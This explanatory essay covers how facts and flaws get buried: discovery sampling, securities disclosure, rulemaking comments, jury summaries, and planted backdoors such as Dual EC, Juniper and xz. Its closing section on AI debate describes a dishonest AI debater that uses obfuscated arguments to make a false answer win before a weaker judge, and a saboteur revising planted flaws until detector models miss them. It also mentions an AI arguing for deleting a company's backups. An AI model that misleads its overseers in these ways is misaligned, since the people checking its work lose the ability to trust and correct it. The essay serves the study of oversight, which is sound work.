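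In a 2011 study, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared computer-assisted review with people reading every document. On five test topics, the assisted reviews found 77% of the relevant documents on average, and the human readers found 59%. About 85% of the documents the assisted reviews selected were relevant, compared with 32% for the readers. But the assisted reviews came from two expert teams, so an ordinary law firm might not have done as well. In 2012 Andrew Peck, a federal judge in New York, approved the method in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*.

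Anyone can check such a review by sampling the documents it discarded. Suppose the software selects 8,000 relevant documents and discards 900,000. A lawyer reads a random sample of 2,000 discarded documents and finds that 10 are relevant, or 0.5%. If the same is true of the rest, the review missed about 0.005 × 900,000 = 4,500 documents. Its recall is then

8,000 / (8,000 + 4,500) = 64%.

The company could truthfully tell the court that 99.5% of the discarded documents were irrelevant, which sounds much better than saying it had missed more than a third of the relevant ones. The estimate is also rough, because the sample contained only ten relevant documents. The 95% confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 2,200 to 8,300, so recall could be anywhere from 49% to 79%.

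Lawyers can use a sample to estimate how many documents the review missed, but the sample is unlikely to include a particular one. A single discarded email that would decide the case has about a 0.2% chance of being among the 2,000 sampled. If lawyers suspect that such an email exists, they do better to work out who would have written it and when, and then read that person's messages from that week.

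### Language models as reviewers

A language model can recognize that an "unfortunate situation" means an accident without a list of synonyms. In February 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared legal AI tools with lawyers on several tasks. The best tool scored about 95% on questions about documents it was given, compared with about 70% for the lawyers. But the lawyers did better than the only tool that attempted research in the archive of American companies' filings, where they first had to find the right document.

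The same month, Ali Modarressi and colleagues published NoLiMa, a test in which the question shares almost no words with the sentence that answers it. For example, a model has to work out which character has been to Dresden from a sentence saying that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House. When the researchers buried such a sentence in about 24,000 words of text, most of the models scored less than half of what they did on short texts. GPT-4o's score fell less, from 99% to 70%.

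These models are old, and their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Review software can also avoid much of the difficulty by giving the model one document at a time. That does not help when facts in different documents matter only in combination, such as a payment in one file and a resignation date in another.

The sampling check works for language models too, because it does not depend on how the software selects documents to discard. But someone other than the model has to judge the sample. If the same model judges it, it may misclassify the same relevant documents again, and the check would then find no missed documents.

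### Signing for the search

Sampling cannot find documents that a company never collected, so Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign each response to a discovery request, certifying that it is based on a reasonable inquiry.

In *Branhaven v. BeefTek* (2013), the plaintiff's lawyer signed a response promising to make the relevant documents available. He had done little more than forward the requests to his client, and nobody had yet looked at two email servers and two laptops that later supplied much of the material. Most of the documents arrived only a couple of business days before the other side was due to question the company's representatives under oath, and in a hard-to-use format. K&L Gates' *Court Awards Sanctions for Discovery Violations* reports that the lawyer came close to admitting that he had been stalling.

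He argued that nobody had hidden anything on purpose. The judge replied that intent was not the test, because his inaction had seriously hampered the defense. She made the company and its lawyers jointly responsible for costs the document dump had caused. This matters because a judge can rarely prove that someone buried a document deliberately, but can often establish that a lawyer signed before looking. Courts must impose a sanction if a lawyer breaks Rule 26(g) without substantial justification, though they have used it sparingly in disputes over electronic documents, according to Carlton Fields' *The Role of Rule 26(g) in E-Discovery*.

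### Buried facts

Investors face a similar problem with the documents companies send them, and usually have no lawyer reading on their behalf. Under American securities law, a document can be misleading even if it contains every necessary fact. In *Werner v. Werner* (2001), the appeals judge Rosenn explained that the "buried facts" doctrine applies when a company hides a fact in a voluminous document, or discloses it in scattered pieces that a reasonable shareholder would not put together.

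The doctrine succeeded in *Blanchette v. Providence & Worcester Co* (Steel, 1977). The Providence & Worcester, a small railroad, gave shareholders one vote for each of their first 50 shares and one for every 20 shares after that. The trustees of the bankrupt Penn Central were its largest shareholder, with 9,551 of the 35,000 shares but only about 525 votes. In July 1976 a Delaware court struck down this rule and gave every share one vote.

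The railroad's managers responded by inviting shareholders to swap their shares for shares in a new company that had the old voting system. On page 3 of the prospectus, they wrote that the new shares would have voting provisions similar to the present ones. The only place shareholders could learn that each of their current shares now carried one vote was a note to the accounts on the next-to-last page.

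After the trustees sued, the managers sent shareholders a letter that described the voting rights correctly. Judge Steel halted the exchange anyway, because the letter did not identify which statements in the prospectus were wrong. Shareholders with both documents would have had to work out which one to believe.

Courts differ over how much work they expect of shareholders. In *Werner*, managers stood to receive about $66 million for their shares after the company gave up its right to buy them at a lower price. The company did not tell shareholders how much of the $66 million came from this change. Rosenn held that they could have calculated it by combining the share numbers and values in two old annual reports. But Richards, Layton & Finger's *Questions Raised on Required Clarity of Disclosures in SEC Filings* (2020) describes a Delaware case in which a financial adviser had an interest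 of about $5.6 million in a deal. Shareholders could work this out only by combining two filings, and the court expected the adviser's conflicts to appear "in plain English in one place".

The Delaware approach is better for facts that bear on whether to trust a recommendation, because a shareholder who doesn't suspect a conflict has no reason to look for the numbers that would reveal it.

The doctrine cannot help when a fact is missing altogether. In *Kas v. Financial General Bankshares, Inc* (Wald, 1986), shareholders complained that a bank had scattered information through a document about two directors who also worked for the investors buying the bank. Judge Patricia Wald found the information clear enough because most of it was within a few pages. In 1991 it emerged that another bank, BCCI, had secretly used some of those investors as fronts, which better organization of the document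 would not have revealed.

### Annual reports that few people compare

Even facts in the expected place can escape notice if the document is long and looks like last year's. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen examined American companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014, using simple measures of how much wording each report shared with the previous one. Most companies changed little of the wording from year to year, and the changes they did make tended to be bad news.

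Share prices hardly reacted when the reports came out, but over the following months the companies that had changed their reports most did worse than those that had changed them least. An investor who bet on this difference would have gained between 0.34 and 0.58 percentage points a month beyond what standard measures of risk explain. The gain reached 1.88 points a month when the comparison used only the section on risks. The bad news was public, but most investors apparently did not compare the new report with the old one.

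A computer can compare two versions of a filing in seconds, so changes buried this way are unusually easy to find. Investors who have read *Lazy Prices* may already have competed away much of the profit from trading on them. Comparing versions does not help with something that was obscure from the start, such as Enron's note about its partnerships.

Since October 1998, the SEC's plain-English rule has required companies to write the cover, summary and risk sections of a prospectus in short sentences and everyday words, and to avoid legal jargon and double negatives. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald found in a 2014 study that prospectuses became noticeably plainer after the rule, as did annual reports, which the rule did not cover.

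But the reports also became longer. Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence found that the typical annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. New requirements on three subjects, including risk factors, accounted for almost all the growth. Regulators had asked companies to write simply but also to cover more. Even a fact stated in a short sentence is easy to miss among 50,000 words. Companies also have little reason to leave out a minor risk, because an investor might sue over one they failed to mention.

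### Filter failure

American regulators have the same incentives working against them, but they have no opponent they can ask for an index. Before an agency such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues a rule, it normally publishes a draft and invites comments. It has to consider every relevant comment, and a court may overturn the rule if the agency ignored an important objection. A court challenge can usually raise only points that somebody made during the comment period.

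The law professor Wendy Wagner argued in a 2010 article that agency rulemaking suffers from "filter failure". A company's lawyers have good reason to submit every objection they can think of in full technical detail, since leaving one out might lose a later lawsuit. Agency staff have to read it all, and nobody charges the company for excess material or limits its length, whereas federal appeals courts normally limit a party's main brief to 13,000 words. Brandolini's law describes a similar imbalance between making false claims and refuting them, but the material in these filings can be entirely accurate.

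The agency then answers the objections at length to protect itself, which makes the final rule harder to read. Groups with less money drop out because they can't afford experts to follow the argument. Wagner calls the result "information capture," in which a party gains control over a decision by making it too expensive for others to take part.

Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters later studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution and found that industry had submitted about four-fifths of the comments and public interest groups about 4%. No public interest group commented on more than half of the rules. This fits Wagner's theory, but small groups might not have commented even on short, simple rules. Some of the detail in industry's comments is also useful, because a factory's engineers may be the only people who know what a filter on its chimney would cost.

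A page limit would make commenters choose their best points. But it would work only if courts stopped overturning rules over objections the limit had excluded, and judges might be reluctant to excuse an agency for missing a serious problem.

### Can a jury follow it?

In American trials, complex evidence often goes to a jury that could not read all of the records. Rule 1006 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party present a summary, chart or calculation in place of documents too voluminous to examine in court, but the party must give its opponents access to the originals.

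In *United States v. Janati* (2004), a health-insurance fraud case, an appeals court relied on the rule to hold that prosecutors could use charts of billing records without putting all of the records in evidence. Some other courts mistakenly told juries that such summaries were not evidence, according to the Federal Bar Association's San Diego chapter. An amendment that took effect in December 2024 makes clear that these summaries are evidence, whether or not the jury also receives the documents. *How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts* (Glover, Patel and Yu, 2025) describes a separate new rule, 107, which covers diagrams and other aids that only help to explain the evidence.

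A summary brings out a few facts buried in a mass of records, but the person who writes it chooses which ones. A chart that adds up 300 payments and leaves out 20 refunds looks as tidy as an honest one. The jury depends on the other side to check the chart against the original records.

In England, a committee led by the senior judge Lord Roskill concluded in 1986 that juries were unsuited to complex fraud trials. It proposed that a judge and two lay members with relevant expertise should try such cases. Walter Merricks, a committee member, dissented because nobody had shown that jurors failed to understand the evidence. The law barred researchers from asking jurors about their deliberations, so neither side could easily prove its point.

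Parliament kept juries but followed other parts of the report. It created the Serious Fraud Office and let judges hold hearings to narrow the issues before a jury heard the case.

Two later trials support opposite views of whether juries can follow complex cases. In 1992 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in the Blue Arrow case, which had lasted a year. The jury had spent 126 days out of court while the lawyers argued, and the judges thought there was a significant risk that it had not understood the case. In 2005 a trial over contracts for London's Jubilee Line collapsed after nearly two years. The psychologist Sally Lloyd-Bostock studied interviews with the jurors and found that they had followed the evidence well. They complained mainly about delays and the disruption to their lives. In both cases, a shorter trial would have removed much of the difficulty.

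A provision of a 2003 law would have allowed trials without a jury in complex fraud cases, but it never came into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2012. In July 2025, the retired judge Sir Brian Leveson recommended that judges try such cases alone. In December, the government said it would adopt this for especially technical and lengthy cases.

A judge sitting alone has an advantage over a jury, regardless of intelligence, because the judge gives written reasons and the jury announces only its verdict. If the judge misread the accounts, an appeal court can find the step where it happened.

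### An adversary with time

Whether a judge or a jury decides the case, someone else usually has to find the buried fact first. Hubbell got its index because its lawyers objected and a judge could order one. A tenant who receives 10,000 pages from a landlord has the same rights under Rule 34 in federal court but probably can't pay anyone to enforce them. A reader also has to notice that something was buried before complaining about it.

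To deter a party from burying evidence, the expected penalty must also exceed the gain. Suppose hiding a memo would save a company $10 million, the other side has a 20% chance of discovering this, and the usual sanction is $200,000 in legal costs. The expected penalty is $40,000, which the company may treat as a business expense. If a party disobeys a discovery order, a judge can go further and treat the disputed facts as proved against that party, or even decide the whole case against it. But first the judge needs time to learn what happened, and the opponent has to keep asking for the missing evidence after the first 400,000 pages arrive.

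## Deliberately hidden flaws in software and cryptographic standards

A programmer who finds a dangerous line of code often can't tell whether someone put it there on purpose, because honest programmers also write dangerous lines by mistake. A damaging memo is different, because a lawyer who finds one among 400,000 pages usually knows what it means.

Deliberate flaws are the hardest for reviewers to deal with, because the author can hide them where reviewers are most likely to skim. If a reviewer finds one anyway, the author can apologize and claim it was a mistake.

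In *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems* (2015), Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues judge the secrecy of a planted weakness by how hard it is to detect, how few people have to know about it, and how easily it passes for an accident. They illustrate the last with a real accident. In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a version of Linux, removed some lines from an encryption library because a debugging tool had flagged them as probable bugs. Without those lines, the random number generator had only about 32,000 possible starting points, few enough for an attacker to try them all. The weakness lasted until May 2008. A saboteur could have made the same change and given the same explanation.

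### Code that passes inspection

In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers write clear, innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, for example by miscounting votes. The 2015 task came from nuclear arms control. Linus Åkesson won with a short, readable program that could lead an inspector to accept a fake warhead as real, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*. The judges rewarded brevity, readability and how plausibly the author could call the error an accident.

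The contest shows that asking for short, plain code, as regulators ask for plain English in a prospectus, is not enough to stop an author who wants to deceive. It does not measure how often reviewers miss such tricks.

A program can have a flaw that does not appear in its source code, the text that programmers write and a compiler translates into instructions for the machine. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler he had altered to add a secret password whenever it translated the login program. When the altered compiler translated its own source code, it put the alterations into the new copy. Thompson could then delete them from the compiler's source code, and someone who read the source code of both programs would find nothing wrong.

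The personal notes *Trusting Trust* say that Thompson really did this to colleagues. One of them noticed that the compiler's file grew by a byte every time it compiled itself.

### Two unexplained constants

Encryption depends on secret random numbers. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard with four methods of generating them. One of these, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones.

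Dual EC uses points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. The standard fixes two points, P and Q. The generator keeps a secret number s and does two things each time it runs.

1. It calculates s × Q and outputs most of the digits of one coordinate.
2. It calculates s × P and uses a coordinate of that point as the next secret number.

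Suppose someone knows a number d such that P = d × Q. They see the output, fill in the missing digits by trying about 65,000 possibilities, and recover s × Q. Multiplying by d then gives

d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P,

which reveals the next secret number and so every later output. Ordinary numbers show the idea. If Q is 7, P is 21 and s is 5, the generator outputs 35 and its next secret is 105. Someone who knows that P is 3 times Q can multiply 35 by 3 and get 105. With ordinary numbers anyone could divide 21 by 7 to find the 3. On the curve nobody can do that division, but whoever chose the points could have started with d.

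Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft announced this at a conference in August 2007. They tested it by replacing Q with a point whose relation to P they knew, and 32 bytes of output were always enough to identify the generator's secret state. They wrote in their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, that they were not accusing NIST of planting anything. A suitable d exists for every choice of P and Q, and they did not know whether anyone had it. A point chosen at random looks the same as one calculated from a known d, so readers of the standard could establish that a back door was possible but not that anyone had intended one.

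### Why the standard survived

In October 2004, John Kelsey, who worked on the standard at NIST, had asked where Q came from. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces the reply from Don Johnson, another participant. Johnson wrote that Q was in essence the public half of a random key. He added that it could have come from a procedure that left no private half, but that the NSA had rejected this idea and he was not allowed to discuss it in public. When others warned of the danger, the NSA answered that it had generated the points in "a secure, classified way".

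NIST added instructions for users who wanted to generate their own points, but products that needed government certification had to use the NSA's. In *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, Kelsey says the danger had not seemed like a real threat, and that as far as NIST knew, nobody ever generated their own points.

After Schneier warned readers of *Wired* against Dual EC in November 2007, NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers and so would not withdraw the method. This left critics to prove something that only the holder of the numbers could have confirmed. NIST could have removed the risk without proof of bad intent by generating new points with a verifiable procedure. Kelsey calls this the obvious choice, but NIST did not take it, partly because at least one company had already built a product with the old points.

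Dual EC turned out to be in dozens of products and was the default in a widely used library from RSA Security, although many cryptographers had assumed that nobody would use it because it was thousands of times slower than the alternatives and its output was measurably biased. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default. In September 2013 newspapers reported that classified memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST told people to stop using Dual EC and dropped it from its draft guidance the following April (NIST, 2014).

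Richard George, a retired NSA official, gave an innocent account in 2014. He said the agency wanted the method for its own use and had been happy for others to choose different points. His explanation does not account for the rule on certification or the payment to RSA. The case against the NSA is strong, but it rests on memos, emails and a payment, none of which a reviewer could have found in the standard.

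### Someone changes the lock

Juniper Networks, which makes equipment for private corporate networks, used Dual EC with its own Q. In 2013 it told customers they were safe because its software passed Dual EC's output through a second generator before using it. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorized code in the software.

In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) worked out what had happened from dozens of old versions of the software. The change that made the encryption breakable only replaced a few constants. Whoever made it had put in a new Q, presumably knowing its secret relation to P, and could then decrypt customers' traffic.

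The second generator should have stopped this. It never ran in the normal configuration, although a quick reading of the code suggested that it ran every time. Two parts of the program shared a counter, and one set it to its final value before the other began. Juniper had introduced the shared counter in the same 2008 release that added Dual EC. That release also lengthened a random value, which the software sends openly, from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs at least 26 bytes to recover Dual EC's secret state.

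Each of these changes looks like ordinary engineering, and they create a backdoor only in combination. Checkoway and colleagues showed this by experiment on a real device, but they do not know whether anyone had the key to Juniper's original Q. PCrisk's *New Investigations Shed Light on the Juniper Attacks* relays a later Bloomberg report that the Pentagon had tied some contracts to Dual EC, and that a Chinese state-sponsored group altered the algorithm in 2012. If that report is correct, China benefited from a weakness that the US government had wanted.

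### The suspicion that was probably wrong

The NSA also supplied the constants behind the elliptic curves in NIST's digital signature standard of 2000, again without explaining them. A fixed procedure scrambles a number, called a seed, to produce part of each curve's formula. This prevents anyone from choosing a curve first and working back to a seed. But someone who secretly knew how to break one curve in a million could have tried a few million seeds and published one that gave a breakable curve.

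Nobody had found such a weakness, but nobody could rule one out, because the seeds would have looked like random numbers however they had been chosen. In 2019 NIST said it had no relevant records, in reply to a request that appears in Weis's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*. The best lead came from the NSA's Jerry Solinas, who remembered scrambling a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". He had forgotten the exact words and died in 2023. Amateur investigators tried to guess the sentence, and the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for it.

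Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the origin of the seeds in October 2026. They came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from the computer's clock, not from a sentence. According to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, the model took less than half an hour, and the employee who posed the problem had not mentioned the joke.

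Valsorda wrote his own program to check this (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). If the generator starts at 1:52:34 a.m. Greenwich time on August 16, 1997, its 1,842nd seed is the one for P-256, a very widely used curve. A seed is 160 bits long, so the match cannot be a coincidence.

The discovery limits what a dishonest NSA could have done. Someone free to choose any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997–98, and any of the first 16 usable seeds after that second, would have had about a billion curves to pick from. The most detailed theory of how the NSA might have cheated required about 10²¹. A weakness that affects one curve in a billion is still possible in principle, but mathematicians have studied these curves for more than 25 years without finding such a weakness. Valsorda could not explain why the NSA skipped about half of the usable seeds, but he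 now recommends the NIST curves over their best-known rival.

Dual EC and the curves both involved unexplained constants from the same agency, so anyone who judged by the agency's reputation would have reached the same verdict on both. The important difference in 2007 was that Shumow and Ferguson could show how a back door in Dual EC would work, while critics of the curves had to suppose a weakness that nobody had seen. Even an honest explanation from the person responsible for the curves had sent investigators in the wrong direction.

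### A helpful stranger

Xz is a free compression program that most Linux systems include, and Lasse Collin maintained it in his spare time. From late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements. In 2022 several other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share the work. Jia Tan gradually gained the right to change the code and publish new versions.

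In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a back door that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux machines over the internet. Most of the malicious code was disguised as test data. The instructions that activated it were in the package that Linux distributors download but not in the public repository, where reviewers would normally read the code.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the xz backdoor that no reviewer had caught. While measuring the speed of a database, he noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning on March 29, 2024. By then the compromised version was in test releases of several Linux systems but had not reached the standard releases that most servers run.

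Freund discovered the back door through a side effect that its author had failed to remove, just as the colleague had noticed Thompson's compiler growing. A more careful saboteur would have left neither clue. We only know about the planted flaws that someone found, so we cannot estimate from these cases how many exist.

Checking Jia Tan's record would not have protected Collin either. More than two years of good work is strong evidence of a programmer's competence but much weaker evidence of honesty, because a patient saboteur would do the same work.

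### The Minnesota patches

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tried to test reviewers directly. In August 2020 they used false names to send a handful of small changes to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each change was supposed to fix a minor bug while creating the conditions for a security flaw, so the researchers called them "hypocrite commits". They said they warned the developers before anyone could add the flaws to Linux.

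The developers had not agreed to take part. In April 2021, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer, banned contributions from the university after another member of the group sent in faulty changes. Wu and Lu apologized and withdrew their paper.

University of Minnesota researchers submitted changes to the Linux kernel that were meant to be faulty, and presented the experiment as proof that such an attack was feasible. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board reported in May 2021 that reviewers had rejected or ignored every change that was actually faulty. There were only three of these, too few to show how reliably reviewers catch planted flaws, since reviewers who catch only half of them would still catch all three one time in eight.

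After the affair, developers reviewed 435 earlier changes from the university, most of which its researchers had sent openly to fix bugs. They found that 349 were correct, 39 still needed fixing, and 25 had already been repaired by later changes, so about 15% of these apparently honest contributions had been faulty. A reviewer who finds a flaw in such a change should usually assume it was a mistake, and a saboteur benefits from that assumption.

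### Taking choices away from the author

Reviewers may miss a planted flaw, and if they find it, they may not be able to prove intent. Many remedies therefore reduce the author's freedom to plant one. Shumow and Ferguson suggested that each user of Dual EC generate a random Q, so that it would not matter whether the NSA knew a secret about the published Q.

Designers who need a fixed constant can derive it by a public procedure, such as scrambling the digits of π. Nobody can choose those digits, so the constant appears beyond suspicion. In 2005 a European group called Brainpool published elliptic curves generated from seeds taken from the digits of π and e.

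But someone still has to choose the recipe. An author could start from π, e or the square root of 2, take the digits in several ways, scramble them with one of several standard functions, and apply different rules for rejecting unsuitable results. Ten options at each of the four stages give 10,000 recipes, and the author can try them all and publish only the one with the desired result. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) treats the problem as working out what the public will accept. It estimates that an author who followed rules like Brainpool's would have enough freedom to exploit a weakness found in one curve in a million. As a demonstration, it presents curves whose constants contain the string "BADA55" but come from respectable-looking recipes. A recipe gives better protection if the author commits to it before anyone can calculate the result, much as scientists register an analysis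 plan before they see the data.

In an open competition, rival designers have a reason to attack each other's work. NIST chose the main modern encryption standard this way. It received 15 acceptable proposals in 1998, cryptographers from around the world spent two years trying to break them, and in 2000 NIST picked one by two Belgians. Dual EC, by contrast, went through committees whose documents cost money to read, and Kelsey later said that the public review had been "not very public".

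### Checking that the program matches its source

A reviewer who has read the source code also needs to know that the program people run came from it. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source gets the same file, bit for bit. If a company's download differs from what independent volunteers produce, someone has tampered with it or made a mistake. Debian and other projects have spent more than a decade removing the small differences, such as embedded dates, that used to keep builds from matching.

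Reproducible builds alone would not have exposed the xz back door, because everyone would have built the same malicious program from the same doctored package. Comparing the package with the public repository could have revealed the extra instructions. A similar comparison caught a back door in 2003, after an intruder added it to a copy of the Linux kernel's source code and an automatic check found that the change was missing from the main copy.

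These comparisons don't stop Thompson's attack if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler. David A. Wheeler's 2009 doctoral dissertation describes a test he developed for that case. Suppose you suspect compiler A and have its source code.

1. Translate A's source with an unrelated compiler, B. This gives a new compiler that should behave as A's source says.
2. Use the new compiler to translate A's source again.
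3. Compare the result with the file that A produces when it translates its own source.

If A has not been tampered with, the two files should be identical, because the compilers that produced them follow the same source code. If A adds something that is not in its source, the files will differ unless B contains a matching trap, so a saboteur would have to corrupt both compilers in advance. Identical files show that A matches its source, but someone still has to read the source.

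Formal verification can replace part of that reading. Programmers state exactly what a program should do, and a proof assistant's kernel checks a proof that it does. If Juniper had specified that all output must pass through the second generator, no one could have proved that its code complied. But a program that implemented Dual EC perfectly would have passed, because the weakness was in the specification.

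### AI as a reviewer

By 2026 AI systems had made it much easier to search for flaws, as curl's maintainers learned from the flood of reports. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reports that a Claude model found an improved attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that had survived two rounds of expert review in a NIST competition. Nobody suspects HAWK's designers of planting the weakness, but a search that finds accidental flaws can also find planted ones that resemble them, and reviewers don't need to know whether a flaw was deliberate to find it.

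A saboteur can use the same tools, running a planted flaw past every available model and revising it until none of them detects it, just as an author can try recipe after recipe for a constant. Defenders have the advantage that published code stays published. A flaw planted in 2026 has to escape both the models its author could test it on and the better ones that people will run on the same code in later years.

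An AI cannot discover a secret like the one behind Dual EC by reading code, however well it reads. To find d from the two published points, it would have to solve the mathematical problem that protects elliptic-curve encryption in general. The origin of the NIST seeds was easier to find because someone had made them with a simple procedure that a computer could repeat. If the NSA had used a good source of randomness and kept no records, the seeds would have been just as harmless, but there would have been no such procedure for Claude to find.

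## Whether the human remedies work for debates between AI systems

A developer worried about hidden flaws in one AI system's work can have a second system argue against that work before a weaker judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method, called AI debate, in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. The judge's verdicts serve as rewards, so the systems should learn to give answers that survive criticism.

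### Following a lie down to one step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example from programming. One debater writes a long change to a program, and the other claims that a function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first debater defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second objects to a single step, which relies on a library of ready-made code, and says that the library does not behave as the first debater thinks. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can now settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

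This can save the judge a lot of work. If an argument has a million steps and each round of debate halves the part in dispute, twenty rounds lead to a single step. An argument for a false conclusion must go wrong somewhere, so a critic who always picks the half with the mistake will end at a step the judge can see is false. A dishonest critic of a sound argument can only end at a true step. Honest debaters should therefore win, as long as they know which half to pick. In the 2018 theory they do know, because debaters are assumed to have unlimited computing power.

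### When neither side can find the flaw

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems. The judges had to do well on a test of critical reasoning but get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they could not solve the problems themselves.

Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop several tricks. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, so the new rules made both sides commit to definite claims. Some used an ambiguous word and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, the rules let an opponent question a teammate of the speaker. The teammate had seen the debate only up to that word and therefore did not know which meaning would later be convenient.

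They found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments, long arguments for a false answer whose faulty step neither debater can find. Their simplest example, slightly adapted here, concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes. The honest debater says that the number is not prime, which a computer can establish quickly without finding the factors. One test relies on the fact that if an odd number n is prime, dividing 2^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^14 by 15 leaves 4, so 15 is not prime, and the calculation does not reveal the factors 3 and 5.

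The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 is prime and supports this with two claims.

1. It has no factor between 2 and some large number X.
2. It has no factor between X and its own square root.

Any number that is not prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so the two claims together would prove the dishonest debater right. The honest debater knows that one of them is false but not which one, so it can only say that one must be wrong. Anyone who could always tell which claim was false could find the secret factor by repeated halving in about a thousand rounds, and nobody knows a practical way to find the factor. But the dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest side's proof that the quick test works must contain a mistake that neither of them can find.

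Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge for long. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring a 617-digit number, so failing to find one is stronger evidence that none exists. Honest and false physics arguments were harder to tell apart. In false arguments about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string, they saw no easy way to find the flaw except by checking every step. Honest arguments were long too. Two had each reached about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

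A liar can make such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first is false. So exactly one assertion is false, and nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The liar can split each assertion again in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, only one false, and a judge who checks fifty at random has about a 5% chance of finding it.

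One reader suggested that the honest debater should start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is too complex to refute. That would work if the honest debater had reasons the judge could check. But a physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may only have a feeling that a certain approach makes things messy. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90% sure of an answer even when they could not write out an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 survey, notes that the honest debater can do no better than guess at random and describes the search for a solution as active research.

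### Trying the human remedies

The table lists what people have done about arguments they could not refute, and whether the judge of an AI debate can use each remedy.

| Remedy | What it needs | Available in AI debate? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside check | Evidence that does not come from the debaters | Only on questions with known or testable answers |
| Independent lines of evidence | Arguments that do not share a mistake | Sometimes |
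| Proves-too-much test | A parallel case with a known answer | Sometimes, if a debater can make one up |
| Dismissal on priors | A well-founded earlier opinion | Seldom |
| Burden of proof on the author | Willingness to reject some true answers | Yes |
| Penalties and reputation | A judge who catches enough lies | Penalties yes, reputation only in part |
| Disclosure of every step | An argument short enough to write out | For shorter arguments |
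| Formal checking | A claim with an exact formal statement | Mostly for mathematics and software |
| Limits on length | Flaws that a critic can explain briefly | Yes |
| Years of waiting | Time, and people who keep looking | Not while training a system |

If an outside check can settle a question, nobody needs to debate it. Developers can still hold debates on questions whose answers they know, to measure how often false arguments win. This gives them an estimate of q, the chance that a bad argument passes, but the estimate may be too low for harder questions, where flaws are easier to hide.

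Independent lines of evidence help because a conclusion can still hold if one of them is wrong. Suppose five pieces of evidence each have a 90% chance of being right, independently of one another. A conclusion that needs all five to be right has a 59% chance of being supported, while one that needs any three has a 99% chance. Barnes has since said that the honest debaters of 2020 might have done better with more arguments that don't need every piece of evidence to be right. But Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, ask whether a judge given three pieces of evidence can tell that they are independent. Some true conclusions also have only one known line of evidence.

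The usual proves-too-much test doesn't expose the argument about RSA-2048, because the argument's reasoning is valid and only a premise is false. A critic could point out that the same two claims, made about 15, would imply that 15 is prime. The liar would answer that 15 has an obvious factor in one of the ranges and RSA-2048 does not.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a more promising test. The critic multiplies two large primes of its own choosing, shows the product to a fresh copy of the opponent, and asks which ranges contain a factor. If the copy answers "none", the critic reveals the primes. However, the copy can say that it does not know, and the critic then has to show that the made-up problem is no harder than the real one. Some problems are also hard to make up with a known answer. For example, producing a Bitcoin mining puzzle together with its solution takes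 as much work as solving one.

A judge who already knows something about the question can dismiss an argument on priors. Fantl's reader can ignore a clever argument against a well-supported belief, and a manager can ignore an AI system's clever argument for deleting all the company's backups. But developers mainly want AI debate for questions that the judge cannot answer. If a judge initially gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and false arguments look exactly as good as true ones, then by Bayes' rule the judge should stay at 50% after hearing the arguments.

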